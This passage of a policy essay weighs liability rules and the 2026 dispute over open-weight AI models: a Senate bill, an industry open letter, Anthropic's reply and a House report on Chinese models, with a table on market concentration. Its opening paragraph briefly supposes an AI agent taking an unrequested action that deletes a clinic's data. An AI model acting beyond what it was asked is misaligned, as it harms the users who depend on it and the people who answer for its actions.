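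The newsletter From the New World proposes nearly the opposite rule, that when someone misuses a model, the user is presumed responsible unless they can show evidence that the fault lay elsewhere. This works well for a criminal's deliberate break-in at a clinic. It works less well when an agent does something nobody asked for, and the newsletter concedes that agents may need different treatment from chatbots. The web-design company would have to prove that the hobbyist's change caused the deletion, and even if it succeeded, the clinic might collect nothing.

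Some senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A draft bill described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would give AI companies a duty of care but also override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, the override might remove claims that victims can bring today.

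### The dispute over open weights

Much of the 2026 argument about these rules began with Kimi K3, which nearly matched American closed models in July. Days later, on 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The Trump administration was also reportedly considering a ban on Chinese ones.

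Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, published an open letter on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signers argued that open weights increase competition, let customers keep control of their data, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers', while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They accepted that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, which is the clinic's problem. They called for protections tied to demonstrated harms, but did not propose who should pay for those harms.

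OpenAI and Google were not among the first signers but joined over the following weekend, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported. Anthropic was then the only leading closed-model company that had declined. By 3 August the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had grown to more than 270 names, including Amazon but not Anthropic or OpenRouter. Signing did not require OpenAI to change its position much, since it already publishes some open models and a letter against "premature" limits leaves room for later limits.

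Most signers of the open-weights letter have something to gain, including Nvidia and hosts such as Together AI, Groq and Lambda. Microsoft, another original signer, hosts OpenAI's closed models on its Azure cloud, though it also earns money from hosting open ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* overlooked this when it said that none of the original signers sold access to a closed frontier model. Vercel, Mozilla and Nathan Lambert's Interconnects, which all publish widely used evidence about open models, also signed.

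Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights as a category. It asked instead for controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei's main reply to the letter's argument about defenders was that equal access would favour the attacker in biology, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

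Anthropic sells only closed models, so restrictions on open ones could bring it customers. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect established companies from competitors. Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, argued that Anthropic opposed a ban in name only and sought to prohibit what makes open models useful. He also doubted the claim that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Claude Fable 5, because Fable 5 had been publicly available only briefly.

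The charge of regulatory capture fits some of Anthropic's conduct better than the rest. Tests that apply equally to open and closed models would cost Anthropic money too. But in October, Hashim (2026) judged in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill the company had circulated was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and thought its business interests had won out over safety. A company trying to burden its rivals with regulation would be unlikely to ask for lighter rules, though light rules can also suit a leading company. A commercial motive doesn't settle whether Amodei is right about biology, just as Nvidia's chip sales don't make the letter wrong about competition.

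#### The House chairs' report

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. DoorDash had signed the July letter. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

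They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. They have a point about switching costs, but a downloaded model doesn't send data to China by itself. The remaining risks, such as hidden flaws in the weights or dependence on Moonshot for the next version, are harder to measure.

### Which rules would spread power

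Rules intended to make someone answerable can also change who is able to compete.

| Proposal | What the clinic would gain | Likely effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Perhaps a safer original model | Favours developers that can afford the process, less so if small ones are exempt |
| Strict liability for derived models | Nothing, because its loss is not catastrophic | Favours closed models, whose providers can patch or withdraw them |
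| Presumption that the user is responsible | A claim against the company | Protects developers of every size, but puts the risk on small users |
| Limits on Chinese models in sensitive work | Nothing | Helps American developers, both open and closed |

Approval favours large companies because much of its cost is fixed. If a full evaluation costs $2 million, a developer with $20 million in annual revenue spends 10 percent of it on one release, while a provider with $10 billion spends 0.02 percent. The original FRONTIER bill tried to avoid this by varying its requirements with developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Exempting small companies leaves a gap, because they can also publish dangerous models. Public funding for evaluations would close that gap with less harm to competition.

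Five years of strict liability would burden open developers most. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a derived model causes $10 billion of damage. The expected cost over five years is $5 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. But a start-up can't pay $10 billion, and an insurer may refuse to cover models that strangers have modified. The developer would probably keep its weights private or publish them through a company with few assets, which would leave victims with little to collect.

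If a restriction on Chinese models covers only federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, other customers can still use Kimi as an alternative to the large providers. A general ban would leave them with Ergo as the best open model, about six months behind the closed models instead of three, and with fewer hosts and developers competing for their work. The chairs' other recommendation, to build up American open models, would reduce that loss, but it will take time. The companies best placed to train such models also include Amazon and Nvidia, which are already among the largest suppliers of the computing that everyone else needs.
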